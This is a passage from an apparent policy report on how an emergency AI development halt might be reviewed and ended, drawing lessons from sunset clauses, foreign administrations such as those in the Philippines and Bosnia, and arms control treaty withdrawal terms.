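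A reviewer of AI risk would have to rerun tests and design new ones as well as read the files, whereas the judges in the Belmarsh case could understand an intelligence summary. Testing would require engineers, a large amount of computing power and perhaps a narrow exemption from the halt. A reviewer that used the holder's AI to search the logs would probably miss whatever the holder had missed. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a public body can build some of this capacity, though even with access it has not always agreed with the companies it tests.

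Either side could capture the reviewer. Most people with the right skills will have worked for a restrained company or will hope to, and the holder may control the reviewer's budget and appointments. Long, non-renewable terms and a budget fixed for the whole mandate would help. WHO lets the decision-maker convene the experts, which would be a poor choice here. The holder and the restrained parties could instead each appoint some members, but the reviewer might then often deadlock, and the default rule would determine whether the mandate continues.

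The default outcome when the reviewer can't reach a finding also determines who gains by hiding evidence. If the halt continues, the mandate holder can prolong it by withholding information. If the halt lapses, companies have a reason to conceal signs that their models are dangerous.

Economic theory suggests a partial remedy. Suppose the holder wants the halt to continue and has a test result that rates the remaining danger from 1 to 10. A holder with a 10 will publish it. The reviewer can then infer from silence that the result is at most 9, so a holder with a 9 will publish too, and so on down the scale until silence implies a 1. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this argument in 1981. It works only if the reviewer can check the result and knows that the holder has one. If the holder might not have run the test, it can hide a low result by staying silent. The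 mandate should therefore list the tests and their dates in advance, so that the reviewer can tell when a result is missing.

The reviewer could then hold missing evidence against whoever withheld it. This is simple when a company withholds evidence, because the restrictions on it would continue. It is harder when the mandate holder does, because the holder would have to lose its post while the halt continued under a successor. No court, legislature or committee has yet had to remove a holder that controlled the world's most capable AI.

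## Do end dates actually end emergency powers?

An end date is meant to end emergency powers without anyone having to determine that the danger has passed. Legislators have set such dates in emergency laws for centuries, through provisions called sunset clauses, with very uneven results.

| Power | Original term | Renewals | Who had to act to extend it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act, 1974 | Six months | About two dozen, plus three replacement Acts | Both houses of Parliament | A permanent law replaced it in 2001 |
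| El Salvador's state of exception, 2022 | 30 days | 57 | The Legislative Assembly | In force, currently to December 27, 2026 |
| US emergency over Iran, 1979 | One year | 46 by November 2025 | The president alone | Still in force in early 2026 |
| France's state of emergency, 2015 | 12 days | Six | Both houses of parliament | Ended in 2017, after a new law kept similar powers |
| Section 215 of the US Patriot Act, 2001 | About four years | Nine | Congress and the president | Lapsed in March 2020 |
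| UK Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Two years | None for most powers | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | Expired in March 2022 |
| Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 2008 | About four and a half years | At least five | Congress and the president | Lapsed in June 2026, but surveillance continues |

### Britain's temporary terrorism law

In November 1974, bombs in Birmingham killed 21 people. A week later the British government introduced the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which let ministers exclude suspects from Great Britain and let the police hold people for up to seven days with a minister's approval. Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary, told the Commons that nobody would want such powers to last "a moment longer than is necessary". Twenty-five years later Jack Straw, a later Home Secretary, quoted the remark while asking MPs to make powers of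 this kind permanent (Hansard, 1999).

The renewal votes soon became routine. In 1977 the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, joked to an almost empty chamber that he was tempted to move the motion formally "so that we can all go home". According to Hansard's *Prevention of Terrorism* (1977), he then told MPs that the police had detained 796 people under the main detention power. Ministers had extended the detention in 250 of those cases and had never refused a formal request. Prosecutors had charged 11 people with offences under the Acts and 98 detainees with other crimes. Rees had no figures for convictions, and he would not say exactly whether the powers had helped the police to catch a well-known IRA gang. MPs therefore had very little evidence on whether the country needed the powers, although they knew how often the police used them.

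The annual votes had some effect. When the Labour opposition abstained in 1982, the government appointed Lord Jellicoe to examine the Act, as the National Council for Civil Liberties' *Prevention of Terrorism Act* (1984) recounts. The 1984 Act had a five-year limit as well as annual votes, but the 1989 Act dropped the limit. By the debate recorded in Hansard (1997), MPs also had a yearly report from an independent lawyer, who recommended renewing everything.

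Labour had attacked exclusion orders and the minister's power to extend detention in several of these debates. Once in office, Straw stopped using exclusion orders and gave the decision on longer detention to judges. But he accepted the advice of another reviewer, Lord Lloyd, that Britain would need special terrorism laws even after peace in Northern Ireland. The Terrorism Act 2000 needed no annual renewal, except for its part on Northern Ireland. Kevin McNamara, a Labour MP who had voted for the 1974 Act, told Straw of "my stupidity" in believing that the 1974 Act would last only six months.

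A quarter-century of review improved the law and also ended the need to renew it. Whether that was a failure depends on whether Lloyd was right about the threat. An AI mandate could also become permanent if each renewal made it fairer and easier to live with, until its holder asked to keep it indefinitely.

### Thirty days, 58 times

El Salvador's constitution limits a suspension of rights to 30 days and allows an extension only if the circumstances that caused the suspension continue. The Legislative Assembly approved the current suspension on March 27, 2022, after a wave of gang murders. Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea prórroga el régimen de excepción una vez más* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the 57th extension on November 24. With the original term, that makes 58 periods of 30 days.

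President Nayib Bukele's party dominates the Assembly, and the previous two extensions each passed with 57 of 60 votes. La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026) puts the number of arrests at more than 93,000. News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026) credits the measure with 1,212 days without a homicide. Government supporters treat this success as a reason to continue, though a reader of the constitution could take it as evidence that the original circumstances have passed. The staff of an AI agency might likewise argue for continuing its mandate after several quiet years.

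This is strong evidence against relying on short terms alone. Few emergency powers have come up for renewal so often, and each vote puts almost no burden on the government.

### An annual notice from the president

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president extend an emergency without a vote in Congress. Congress passed the Act partly because four old emergencies were still in force, one of them from 1933. Under the Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the preceding 90 days, the president publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. By November 2025, presidents had extended the Iranian hostage emergency of November 1979 46 times.

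The Act also requires both houses of Congress to meet every six months to consider voting on each emergency. For decades they mostly ignored this duty. Congress could at first end an emergency without the president's agreement, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling invalidated such provisions, and since 1985 the president has been able to veto a resolution ending an emergency. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, when President Biden signed its resolution about a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

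The annual end date keeps forgotten emergencies from continuing. It does very little to end one that the president finds useful, because the president both benefits from the power and renews it. The renewal notices are usually a few paragraphs long and repeat that the threat persists.

### How France ended its emergency

After the Paris attacks of November 13, 2015, the French government declared a state of emergency, which let officials search homes without a judge's warrant and confine suspects to their houses. It could last 12 days without parliament's approval. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6.

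Members had better information than the British MPs of 1977, because an Assembly committee monitored the powers continuously. In January 2016 its chairman, Jean-Jacques Urvoas, said that most of the benefit was already past. Parliament extended the emergency the next month anyway. On July 14 President Hollande announced that the emergency would end on July 26. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and within a week parliament had extended the emergency by six months.

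The emergency ended on November 1, 2017, two days after President Macron signed a law that put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. The interior minister could still restrict a suspect's movements, but the police now needed a judge's approval for a search. Parliament set these measures to expire in December 2020, extended them to July 2021, and then made them permanent. Counting this case as a success for temporary powers because the emergency formally ended would overlook the powers that remained.

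### Powers that did lapse

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records through a secret court. When Congress renewed it in 2011, many members did not know that the government was using it to collect the phone records of most Americans. They found out in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and Congress ended the bulk collection when it next renewed the section in 2015. In 2020 the House and Senate passed different versions of another extension, President Trump threatened a veto, and the two chambers never settled their differences, so the section was not renewed. By then the National Security Agency had given up its remaining phone-records programme, so the government had less to lose. The FBI could also keep using section 215 in investigations that had begun before it expired.

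The British government let most of the Coronavirus Act expire in March 2022 because it no longer wanted the powers. Ministers had reported on them every two months, and the Commons could have ended them at votes held every six months. It voted to keep them all three times, by 330 to 24, then by 484 to 76, and then without a formal count. The expiry also mattered less than it appears to, because England's lockdowns rested mainly on a 1984 public health law that had no end date and is still available.

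Canada came closer to deliberately refusing an extension. Its 2001 terrorism law gave powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning a five-year term, and in 2007 a minority government lost the vote to extend them, 159 to 124. Parliament brought both powers back in 2013.

### Surveillance after the lapse of section 702

Section 702 lets US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. It had about 350,000 targets in 2025. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Executives probably value few powers more, yet Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026.

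*Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a surveillance authority close to expiring amid a failed House vote and a separate quarrel over who should be acting intelligence chief. Members of both parties helped defeat a temporary extension, though nobody had decided that the danger was over.

Collection continued anyway. A special court approves the programme for a year at a time and had reportedly done so in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire and the court can still punish a company for disobeying them. The court had reached a similar conclusion in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law lapsed. Two senior senators also suggested drafting an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

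The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the agencies would generally have to show a court probable cause for each target, a drastic change. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that some members hoped to attach the restoration to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, but that this was still undecided on November 18. Congress extended section 702 the same way in December 2023.

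The drafters of an AI mandate would need to decide what happens to orders issued just before the end date. If these orders could outlast the mandate, a one-year ban on a company's training runs could continue for up to a year after the mandate ended. It might be wise to keep some orders in force for monitoring, but the restrained parties should know this from the start.

### Do end dates make legislators think again?

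*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) gives the best-developed case for sunsets. A law passed soon after a shock rests on poor information and possibly exaggerated fear. A later vote lets legislators use what they have learned since, and some of the fear may have faded by then. Gersen concedes that this benefit could disappear if legislators examine a law less carefully because it is temporary.

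Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that an end date persuades doubtful legislators to accept a harsh law, and that later votes fail to correct it. Berman also argues that supporters of sunsets expect the crisis atmosphere to pass and underestimate the president's influence over security policy.

The first half of Berman's argument is hard to test because nobody can observe how the same legislature would have voted without the date. McNamara's regret seems to fit the argument, but he also recalled whispered threats in 1974 that capital punishment would return if the Act failed, so the date may not have decided his vote.

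The evidence on whether renewals correct anything is mixed. Congress added privacy protections when it renewed the Patriot Act in 2006. But *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (PSA Parliaments, 2016) notes that in October 2016 the House of Commons approved extending powers over terrorism suspects without any debate. Blackbourn (2016), in *Do sunset clauses work?*, finds that sunset clauses in British and Australian terrorism laws have rarely ended the measures, and infers that legislators include them mainly to make sure that parliament reviews the measures again.

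Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, cites section 702 as evidence that repeated renewal improves deliberation. Its 2024 renewal is a good test of that claim, but the result is ambiguous. Himes (2026), in *One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*, credits the renewal with more than 50 reforms. Goitein (2026) objects that it also vastly expanded the range of companies that the government can compel to help. The FBI's reported searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but Goitein adds that the FBI does not track all its searches. The 2024 law also wrote existing FBI procedures into statute, so the renewal vote does not fully explain the fall. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to adopt those procedures, though that is a guess.

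These cases don't show how often sunsets work, because scholars and journalists write mostly about contested powers and rarely about minor ones that expire on time. Some well-known laws did end on schedule, including the US Sedition Act in 1801 and the federal ban on assault weapons in 2004. Legislators may also be more likely to put end dates on laws they already distrust, so a simple comparison with permanent laws could mislead.

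### The price of renewal

A simple inequality explains much of the difference between these cases. Let *b* be the political benefit of keeping a power, as judged by whoever decides, *r* the political effort needed to renew it, and *q* the effort needed to repeal it. A temporary power survives if *b* is greater than *r*, while a permanent one survives if *b* is greater than −*q*, because people will put up with a mildly harmful law if repealing it is too much trouble. The end date therefore changes the outcome only when *b* lies between −*q* and *r*.

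Under the National Emergencies Act, *r* is the effort of signing a notice. In El Salvador, it is one more vote in an Assembly that the president's party controls. In Britain, ministers faced a short debate each year. *r* was much higher for section 702, which needed a majority in two divided chambers, and its renewal was not guaranteed even though it was of great value to the intelligence agencies. Attaching it to the defence bill would reduce *r* even if nobody's opinion of surveillance changed.

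For an AI mandate, the renewal procedure matters more than the length of the term. A one-year term that the holder can extend by notice is a weaker limit than a five-year term that can be renewed only by a separate recorded vote, based on evidence the holder did not choose. Bans on attaching the renewal to other bills and on re-declaring the emergency under another law would also help.

The comparison with domestic law has limits. The governments in these cases obeyed a lapse or found a lawful way around it, but a mandate holder that controls powerful AI might ignore it. Their legislatures could also restore a lapsed power later, as Canada's did, whereas an AI company might train a dangerous system before a lapsed halt is restored. Making renewal difficult enough to keep it from becoming a habit also means accepting that the halt may end because of a dispute over who should run an intelligence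 agency.

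## What happened when foreign administrations left on a date, or waited until a country was ready?

The closest precedents for ending an AI mandate when its successor institutions are ready are foreign administrations that promised to leave once local institutions could manage without them. The United States made that promise in the Philippines, Britain in Iraq, and a group of governments in Bosnia. For a time, the United States also tied its troop withdrawal from Afghanistan to similar conditions.

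The analogy is weakest in its stakes. A colonized people has a right to govern itself whether or not outsiders think it is ready, but an AI company has no comparable right to train a dangerous model. A government that fails after independence mostly harms its own people and neighbours, while a failed AI regulator could endanger everyone. Staying too long was therefore a more serious wrong in these countries than it would be in an AI halt, and leaving too early was usually a less serious one.

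| Case | Test for leaving | Who judged readiness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 1916 | A "stable government" | The US president and Congress | Still under American rule 18 years later |
| Philippines, 1934 | A ten-year transition | Nobody, once the transition had begun | Independence on schedule in 1946 |
| Iraq, 1931 | Five criteria, plus guarantees for minorities and foreigners | The League of Nations, mostly on British evidence | Independence in 1932 |
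| Bosnia, 2006 | June 30, 2007, subject to review | The governments supervising the peace | Postponed for a year, then abandoned |
| Bosnia, 2008 | Five objectives and two conditions | The same governments | Still unmet in December 2026 |
| Afghanistan, 2017 | "Conditions on the ground" | The US government | Replaced by a date |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | A date, eventually August 31 | Nobody | The government fell on August 15 |

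### The Philippines under a condition and then a date

The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and then fought a war against Filipinos who wanted independence. In the preamble to the Jones Act of 1916, Congress declared that it would recognize Philippine independence "as soon as a stable government can be established therein". Congress did not define a stable government or assign anyone to certify one. The Senate had passed an amendment requiring withdrawal within two to four years, but the House rejected it.

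In December 1920 President Wilson told Congress that the Filipinos had met the condition. His party had just lost the election, and Congress did nothing. His successor, Warren Harding, sent General Leonard Wood and W. Cameron Forbes, a former governor-general of the islands, to investigate. After visiting 48 of the 49 provinces, they reported in October 1921 that the people were happy, peaceful and mostly prosperous, but recommended that American rule continue until Filipinos had mastered the powers they already held. They also found the country economically and militarily unprepared to maintain its independence.

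In the ten months between the two findings, the Philippines changed little, but a new administration took office in Washington and the test expanded from stable government to include defence and the economy. Wood then became governor-general himself. In 1923 the Filipino members of his cabinet resigned together over what they saw as his interference in their work.

The Tydings–McDuffie Act of 1934 replaced the condition with a timetable. Filipinos would write a constitution, govern themselves as a Commonwealth for ten years, and become independent on the following July 4. The Commonwealth began in November 1935. Japan invaded six years later and occupied the islands for most of the war, and the Commonwealth government went into exile. The United States still recognized independence on July 4, 1946.

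Anyone judging whether the Philippines was ready for independence in 1946 could have made a strong case for delay, since Manila was in ruins and an armed rebellion was starting in the countryside. The new state survived, although the United States obtained trade privileges and kept military bases there for decades.

Congress set the date for Philippine independence when many Americans wanted to be rid of the islands. During the Depression, American farmers wanted tariffs on Philippine sugar and coconut oil, and labour unions wanted to keep Filipino workers out. The Act provided for both tariffs and an immigration quota of 50 people a year. The date may therefore have resulted from the wish to leave more than it caused the departure, so the Philippine case doesn't by itself show that a date works better than a condition.

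The date did change the default. Under the Jones Act, an American government could stay in the Philippines by doing nothing. After 1934 it would have needed a new law to stay, and by 1946 many of the farmers' and unions' original reasons for backing independence had faded.

### How Iraq passed its test

Britain governed Iraq after the First World War under a mandate from the League of Nations, and by 1929 it wanted the mandate to end. A treaty signed in 1930 would let Britain keep air bases and much of its influence in Iraq at lower cost. No mandate of this kind had ended before, so the League's Council asked its Permanent Mandates Commission what a country should have to show before its mandate could end.

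In 1931 the Commission gave a better test than "stable government". A territory needed a settled government that could run essential services. It also had to be able to defend its independence, keep the peace throughout its territory and cover its own expenses. Its laws and courts had to give equal justice to all, and the new state had to guarantee the rights of minorities and foreigners.

The Commission had no inspectors in Iraq and depended heavily on Britain's reports. Several members doubted that minorities would be safe. Sir Francis Humphrys, the British high commissioner, assured them that Britain would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy of confidence, and they gave way. Iraq signed the guarantees and joined the League as an independent state in October 1932.

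Ten months later, Iraqi soldiers and tribesmen killed Assyrian Christians in and around the northern town of Simele. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand. The army commander in the north, Bakr Sidqi, became a national hero and led a military coup in 1936. The League received complaints but did little to enforce Iraq's promises.

More precise criteria would probably not have prevented this, because the Commission had already asked about equal justice and public peace. It lacked evidence of its own, and its main witness, Britain, wanted a favourable verdict. Britain wanted to leave, whereas most worries about letting a mandate holder judge its own exit concern one that wants to stay. The holder of an AI mandate could also want to leave, if enforcing the halt became expensive or if it wanted to resume its own AI development.

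Waiting might not have protected the Assyrians either. Britain had recruited many of them as soldiers, which was one reason other Iraqis resented them, and several more years of recruitment could have deepened that resentment. Still, the guarantees gave little protection once nobody was willing to enforce them. Companies leaving an AI halt might promise to keep certain safeguards, and those promises would have the same problem if the holder of the AI mandate had dissolved its inspectorate.

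### Bosnia's move from a date to conditions

The Dayton Agreement of 1995 ended Bosnia's war and left a weak central government above two autonomous entities: Republika Srpska, which is mainly Serb, and the Federation, which is mainly Bosniak and Croat. A High Representative oversees the agreement on behalf of the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and international bodies. Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) describes the "Bonn powers", which let the High Representative impose laws and remove officials.

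In June 2006 the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council (PIC) told the Office of the High Representative (OHR) to prepare to close on June 30, 2007. Under the *Communique by the PIC Steering Board* (2006), the Board would also "review and confirm" the closure early in 2007. The office would therefore stay open unless the Board acted again, so the date was much less binding than the one in the Tydings–McDuffie Act.

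The Board never confirmed the original closing date. In a statement published by OHR (2007), the High Representative, Christian Schwarz-Schilling, explained that he had proposed a one-year extension based on his own analysis and that the Board had endorsed his position. Self-interest does not obviously explain his proposal, because he had already announced that he would leave by the middle of the year. The International Crisis Group's *Ensuring Bosnia's Future* (2007) also argued that the country was not ready and that this was no time to disengage. The new target was June 30, 2008, though a footnote in the Peace Implementation Council's *Communiqué by the PIC Steering Board* (2007) records that Russia did not join the consensus.

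In February 2008 the Board abandoned fixed dates. OHR's *Transcript of the International Agencies' Joint Press Conference* describes the new goal as "an end state rather than an end date". The Peace Implementation Council (2008) set five objectives and two conditions, now known as "5+2". Most of the assessments below come from OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026), which covers the six months to April 15, 2026.

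| Requirement | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Divide property between the state and other levels of government | No progress, and a settlement is highly unlikely in the short to medium term |
| Settle the ownership of defence property | Unresolved, and OHR treats it together with state property |
| Complete the arbitration award for Brčko, a self-governing district | Generally positive, despite a dispute over Republika Srpska's plans to operate there |
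| Fiscal sustainability | Fragile, with state institutions on temporary financing for most of 2025 and again from January 2026 |
| Entrench the rule of law | No progress on new laws for the state court and the council that oversees judges and prosecutors |
| Sign a Stabilisation and Association Agreement with the EU | Done in June 2008 |
| A positive assessment by the Steering Board, based on full compliance with Dayton | Not given |

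A leaked cable from the US Embassy in Sarajevo, *Bosnia* (2008), noted that Bosnia had met the most definite requirement within four months. Some of the other requirements also had definite tests. To demonstrate the rule of law, Bosnia had to adopt a war crimes strategy, a law on aliens and asylum, and a strategy for reforming the justice sector, and it adopted all three in 2008. Eighteen years later, OHR's assessment of the same objective covers corruption, obstructed appointments and court rulings that the authorities in Republika Srpska ignore.

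Those authorities could fairly complain that the test has changed. The Board could reply that three documents were never enough to entrench the rule of law. The public finance objective has the same problem. It called for a national fiscal council, which now exists, but OHR reports failed attempts to convene it and only five state budgets adopted on time in 25 years. Institutional readiness seems as hard to specify in writing as alignment.

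### Who could block the closure

Republika Srpska's government wants Bosnia's Office of the High Representative closed, but it can also prevent the closure by blocking one of the conditions for it, the division of state property. That division requires a law that follows the Constitutional Court's rulings, which the entity's authorities reject. When members of the state parliament proposed such a law in November 2025, parties from Republika Srpska and the main Croat party opposed it. According to RTRS's *Влада Српске*, the entity's government told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the 5+2 agenda, which sets the conditions for closure, had no legal basis.

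The entity may care more about controlling land, forests and public buildings than about getting rid of a foreign diplomat. Politicians who value the High Representative's protection also have less reason to compromise, because a deadlock keeps the office open. A condition that needs both sides' cooperation can therefore fail even when one side badly wants the mandate to end.

Parties that benefit from delay could also obstruct the institutions meant to succeed an emergency AI mandate. If a halt ended only once Washington and Beijing had jointly set up an inspectorate, the government that was further behind in AI could prolong the halt by refusing to agree on the inspectorate's budget. A company that was ahead and expected stricter rules from the new body might quietly obstruct it too.

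The last Bosnian condition, a positive assessment by the supervising governments, gives them a further veto because they can withhold it even if every other condition is met. By 2026 those governments agreed on little. Christian Schmidt, the High Representative, announced his resignation in May, under pressure from the Trump administration according to Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026). *BiH između Washingtona i Bruxellesa* (Madžarević, 2026) reports that the United States and the EU backed rival candidates to replace him. Louis Crishock, an American diplomat, has run the office in an acting capacity since July 1.

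Both sides in that contest describe the goal in nearly the same words. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said success would come when nobody needed the post. The US representative at the Security Council said a successful High Representative works towards being out of a job, as Dnevnik.ba's *Američka predstavnica u UN-u* (2026) reports. Russia wants the office closed and disputes Crishock's legitimacy, according to Federalna's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH* (2026).

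When the Board met in Sarajevo on December 1, there was still no agreement on a successor to the High Representative, and the office still could not close until the 5+2 agenda was met (Federalna, *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a*, 2026). In October, Christopher Geidt, a member of the House of Lords, had suggested that the Council appoint one last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline (Klix.ba, *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR*, 2026). His proposal would return the office to roughly where it was in 2006.

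None of this proves that the office should have closed in 2007. Bosnia has stayed at peace even though Republika Srpska's leaders have repeatedly threatened secession, and the office may have helped to prevent a second war. Nobody can tell without closing it, just as nobody can tell whether an AI halt is preventing harm while nothing goes wrong without ending the halt.

### Afghanistan's conditions and the date that replaced them

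In August 2017 President Trump announced that conditions on the ground would guide American strategy in Afghanistan instead of "arbitrary timetables". His predecessor, Barack Obama, had set several dates for reducing or withdrawing troops, and critics said these dates encouraged the Taliban to wait.

The conditions for withdrawing from Afghanistan did not last either. In the Doha agreement of February 2020, the United States agreed to withdraw all its forces within 14 months. The Taliban agreed to keep al-Qaeda from using Afghan soil to threaten other countries, and to start talks with the Afghan government, which was not a party to the deal. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, later testified that the Taliban had refrained from attacking American forces but had not fully honoured any other condition. The withdrawal went ahead anyway, though President Biden moved its completion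 from May 1, 2021 to September 11 and then to August 31. The Taliban entered Kabul on August 15, before the withdrawal was complete.

One reading is that the date caused the collapse. Afghan soldiers learned that American air support was ending, and Taliban commanders could offer them safe passage in return for surrender. The contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft also left. In 2022 the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction called the decision to withdraw troops and contractors the single most important factor in the army's collapse.

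Biden thought waiting would not have helped. The United States had spent 20 years and more than $80 billion on the Afghan forces, and he asked how many more years would be enough. Only about 2,500 American troops remained when he took office. If they had stayed, the Taliban would probably have resumed attacking them, and he might have had to send more.

The inspector general also stressed that the Afghan forces still could not sustain themselves, so the finding supports part of each reading. The date largely explains why the government fell in August 2021, but it doesn't show that the government would have been ready in 2025. Soviet troops had also left Afghanistan by an agreed date, in February 1989, and the government they left behind survived for three years, until shortly after Moscow stopped its aid. Continued support after departure may therefore matter as much as the choice between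 a date and a condition.

American officials had also measured readiness badly. The Pentagon changed its top rating for Afghan units from "independent" to "independent with advisors", and congressional auditors found in 2012 that this partly explained why more units were earning that rating. In 2019 the military stopped assessing which districts the government controlled. By then it was hard to tell from the official figures whether Afghanistan was getting closer to meeting the conditions.

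An AI regulator could earn a similar rating. It might perform well for years while relying on the holder's monitoring systems, computing power and engineers, and then fail within weeks of losing them. A better test would make the regulator work without that help for several months while the holder could still step in. The holder would have to let the regulator handle ordinary mistakes itself, though, or the trial would only measure how well the regulator works with advisers.

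### Does tutelage delay readiness?

People learn to govern partly by governing, and they have less reason to settle hard questions if someone else will. In 2003 the analysts Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin compared the High Representative's powers in Bosnia to those of the British Raj in India, and argued that rule by decree was holding back democratic politics. If they were right, waiting for readiness can be self-defeating, because the foreign administration helps cause the weakness that justifies its presence. Republika Srpska's government makes a more partisan version of this complaint in SRNA's *Srpska committed to Dayton, constitutional order being undermined by the OHR*.

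OHR's report contains some support for the argument. In 2022 the High Representative decreed that state institutions would keep receiving temporary financing whenever parliament failed to pass a budget. This kept the state running, but it also reduced the consequences for politicians who failed to pass a budget. In early 2026 the High Representative faced renewed calls to use the office's powers to remove obstacles to investment caused by the property dispute.

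There is evidence on the other side, however. Late budgets were common long before 2022. In a report published by the United Nations (2006), Schwarz-Schilling said he would not make laws in parliament's place or step in whenever politicians failed to do their jobs. The next year he concluded that the office had to stay. His successors tried "domestic ownership" again in 2025 and 2026, and OHR reports that political leaders did not leave their entrenched positions. These trials were imperfect because everyone knew the High Representative could still intervene.

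Intervention has sometimes strengthened a local institution. As High Representative, Schmidt used his powers to secure money for electronic voter identification after the state finance ministry had obstructed it. The technology worked without major problems in the October 2026 elections, according to the OHR report reprinted in Slobodna Bosna's *OGLASIO SE OHR* (2026). Bosnia's election commission, not the High Representative, ran the elections.

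In 1960, the UN General Assembly declared that a colony's inadequate preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". That principle was right for colonies, whose people were entitled to make their own mistakes, but it does not apply to AI.

The learning problem does carry over to an AI mandate. If the holder makes every difficult decision for ten years, the successor institutions will start with no experience of refusing a powerful company or settling a dispute between governments. The holder could let them decide real cases early, starting with licences for systems well below the cap, where a bad decision would do limited harm, though they would still have no practice with the most dangerous systems.

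## What do arms control treaties show about limited and unlimited duration?

Unlike foreign administrations, which governed people who had not invited them, arms control treaties bind only the states that join them, and almost all let members leave. They are therefore a fairly good guide to an AI halt that rival governments negotiate, but a poor guide to an imposed one.

### Terms, renewals and exits

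Most arms control treaties set their duration with some combination of four clauses. A fixed-term clause ends the treaty after a stated number of years. A renewal clause lets the parties extend that term, sometimes only once. An unlimited-duration clause gives the treaty no end date. A withdrawal clause lets a member leave after giving notice, normally under the "extraordinary events" test that the MIRI draft borrowed.

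Drafters can combine duration, renewal and withdrawal clauses almost as they like. START, for example, had a 15-year term, could be renewed for five years at a time, and gave parties a right to withdraw throughout. Finke describes the clauses of most of the treaties below.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to withdraw | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 25 years, then a conference; unlimited since 1995 | Three months | In force, though North Korea says it has left |
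| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | Ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | In force; nobody has withdrawn |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Unlimited | Six months | Ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, renewable | Six months | Expired in 2009 |
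| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | Three months | Expired in February 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months, or longer during a war | In force, without any nuclear-armed state |

(Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets it at three.)

A member that wants to leave decides for itself whether events are extraordinary. It must give its reasons, but it doesn't need a court or council to accept them. In practice, any member can leave most of these "unlimited" treaties within a year. Finke proposes a notice period of four months for an AI agreement. Most of the 86 agreements that the political scientist Barbara Koremenos and a co-author studied give the other members longer to prepare (four months is at the 28th percentile).

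A treaty with no withdrawal clause is harder to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member can withdraw from one only if all the parties consent, they originally meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no withdrawal clause, and the UN Secretary-General replied that it would need every other member's agreement. North Korea remained a party, but this did very little for the rights of North Koreans. Drafters could make an AI treaty permanent on paper in the same way, but a government that badly wanted to leave would probably break it, and some governments would refuse to sign it.

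### Two exits from unlimited treaties

On May 26, 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow: a five-year agreement on offensive missiles and the ABM Treaty, which restricted missile defences and had no end date. When the five-year agreement expired in 1977, both governments said they would keep to it while they negotiated a successor. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew because its president wanted to build defences the treaty prohibited.

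George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. Finke quotes his explanation that the treaty hindered the development of protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". This stretched the treaty's requirement of an extraordinary event, since American officials had been discussing such missiles for years. Russia called the decision a mistake but could not block it. The treaty ended six months later, and the next day Russia abandoned START II, an agreement on reducing warheads that had never entered into force.

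North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and had to give only the one remaining day of notice. Many governments reject this claim, and the United States still regards North Korea as a member in violation of the treaty. The dispute has had little practical effect, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

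North Korea separated its first plutonium while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so even a full three months' notice would have come late in its effort to build a bomb. A state could likewise train researchers and accumulate chips under an AI agreement, and then leave. None of the nuclear treaties in the table has a rule like the one in the MIRI draft, which requires a departing state to give up its large chip clusters.

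### The 1995 decision on the NPT

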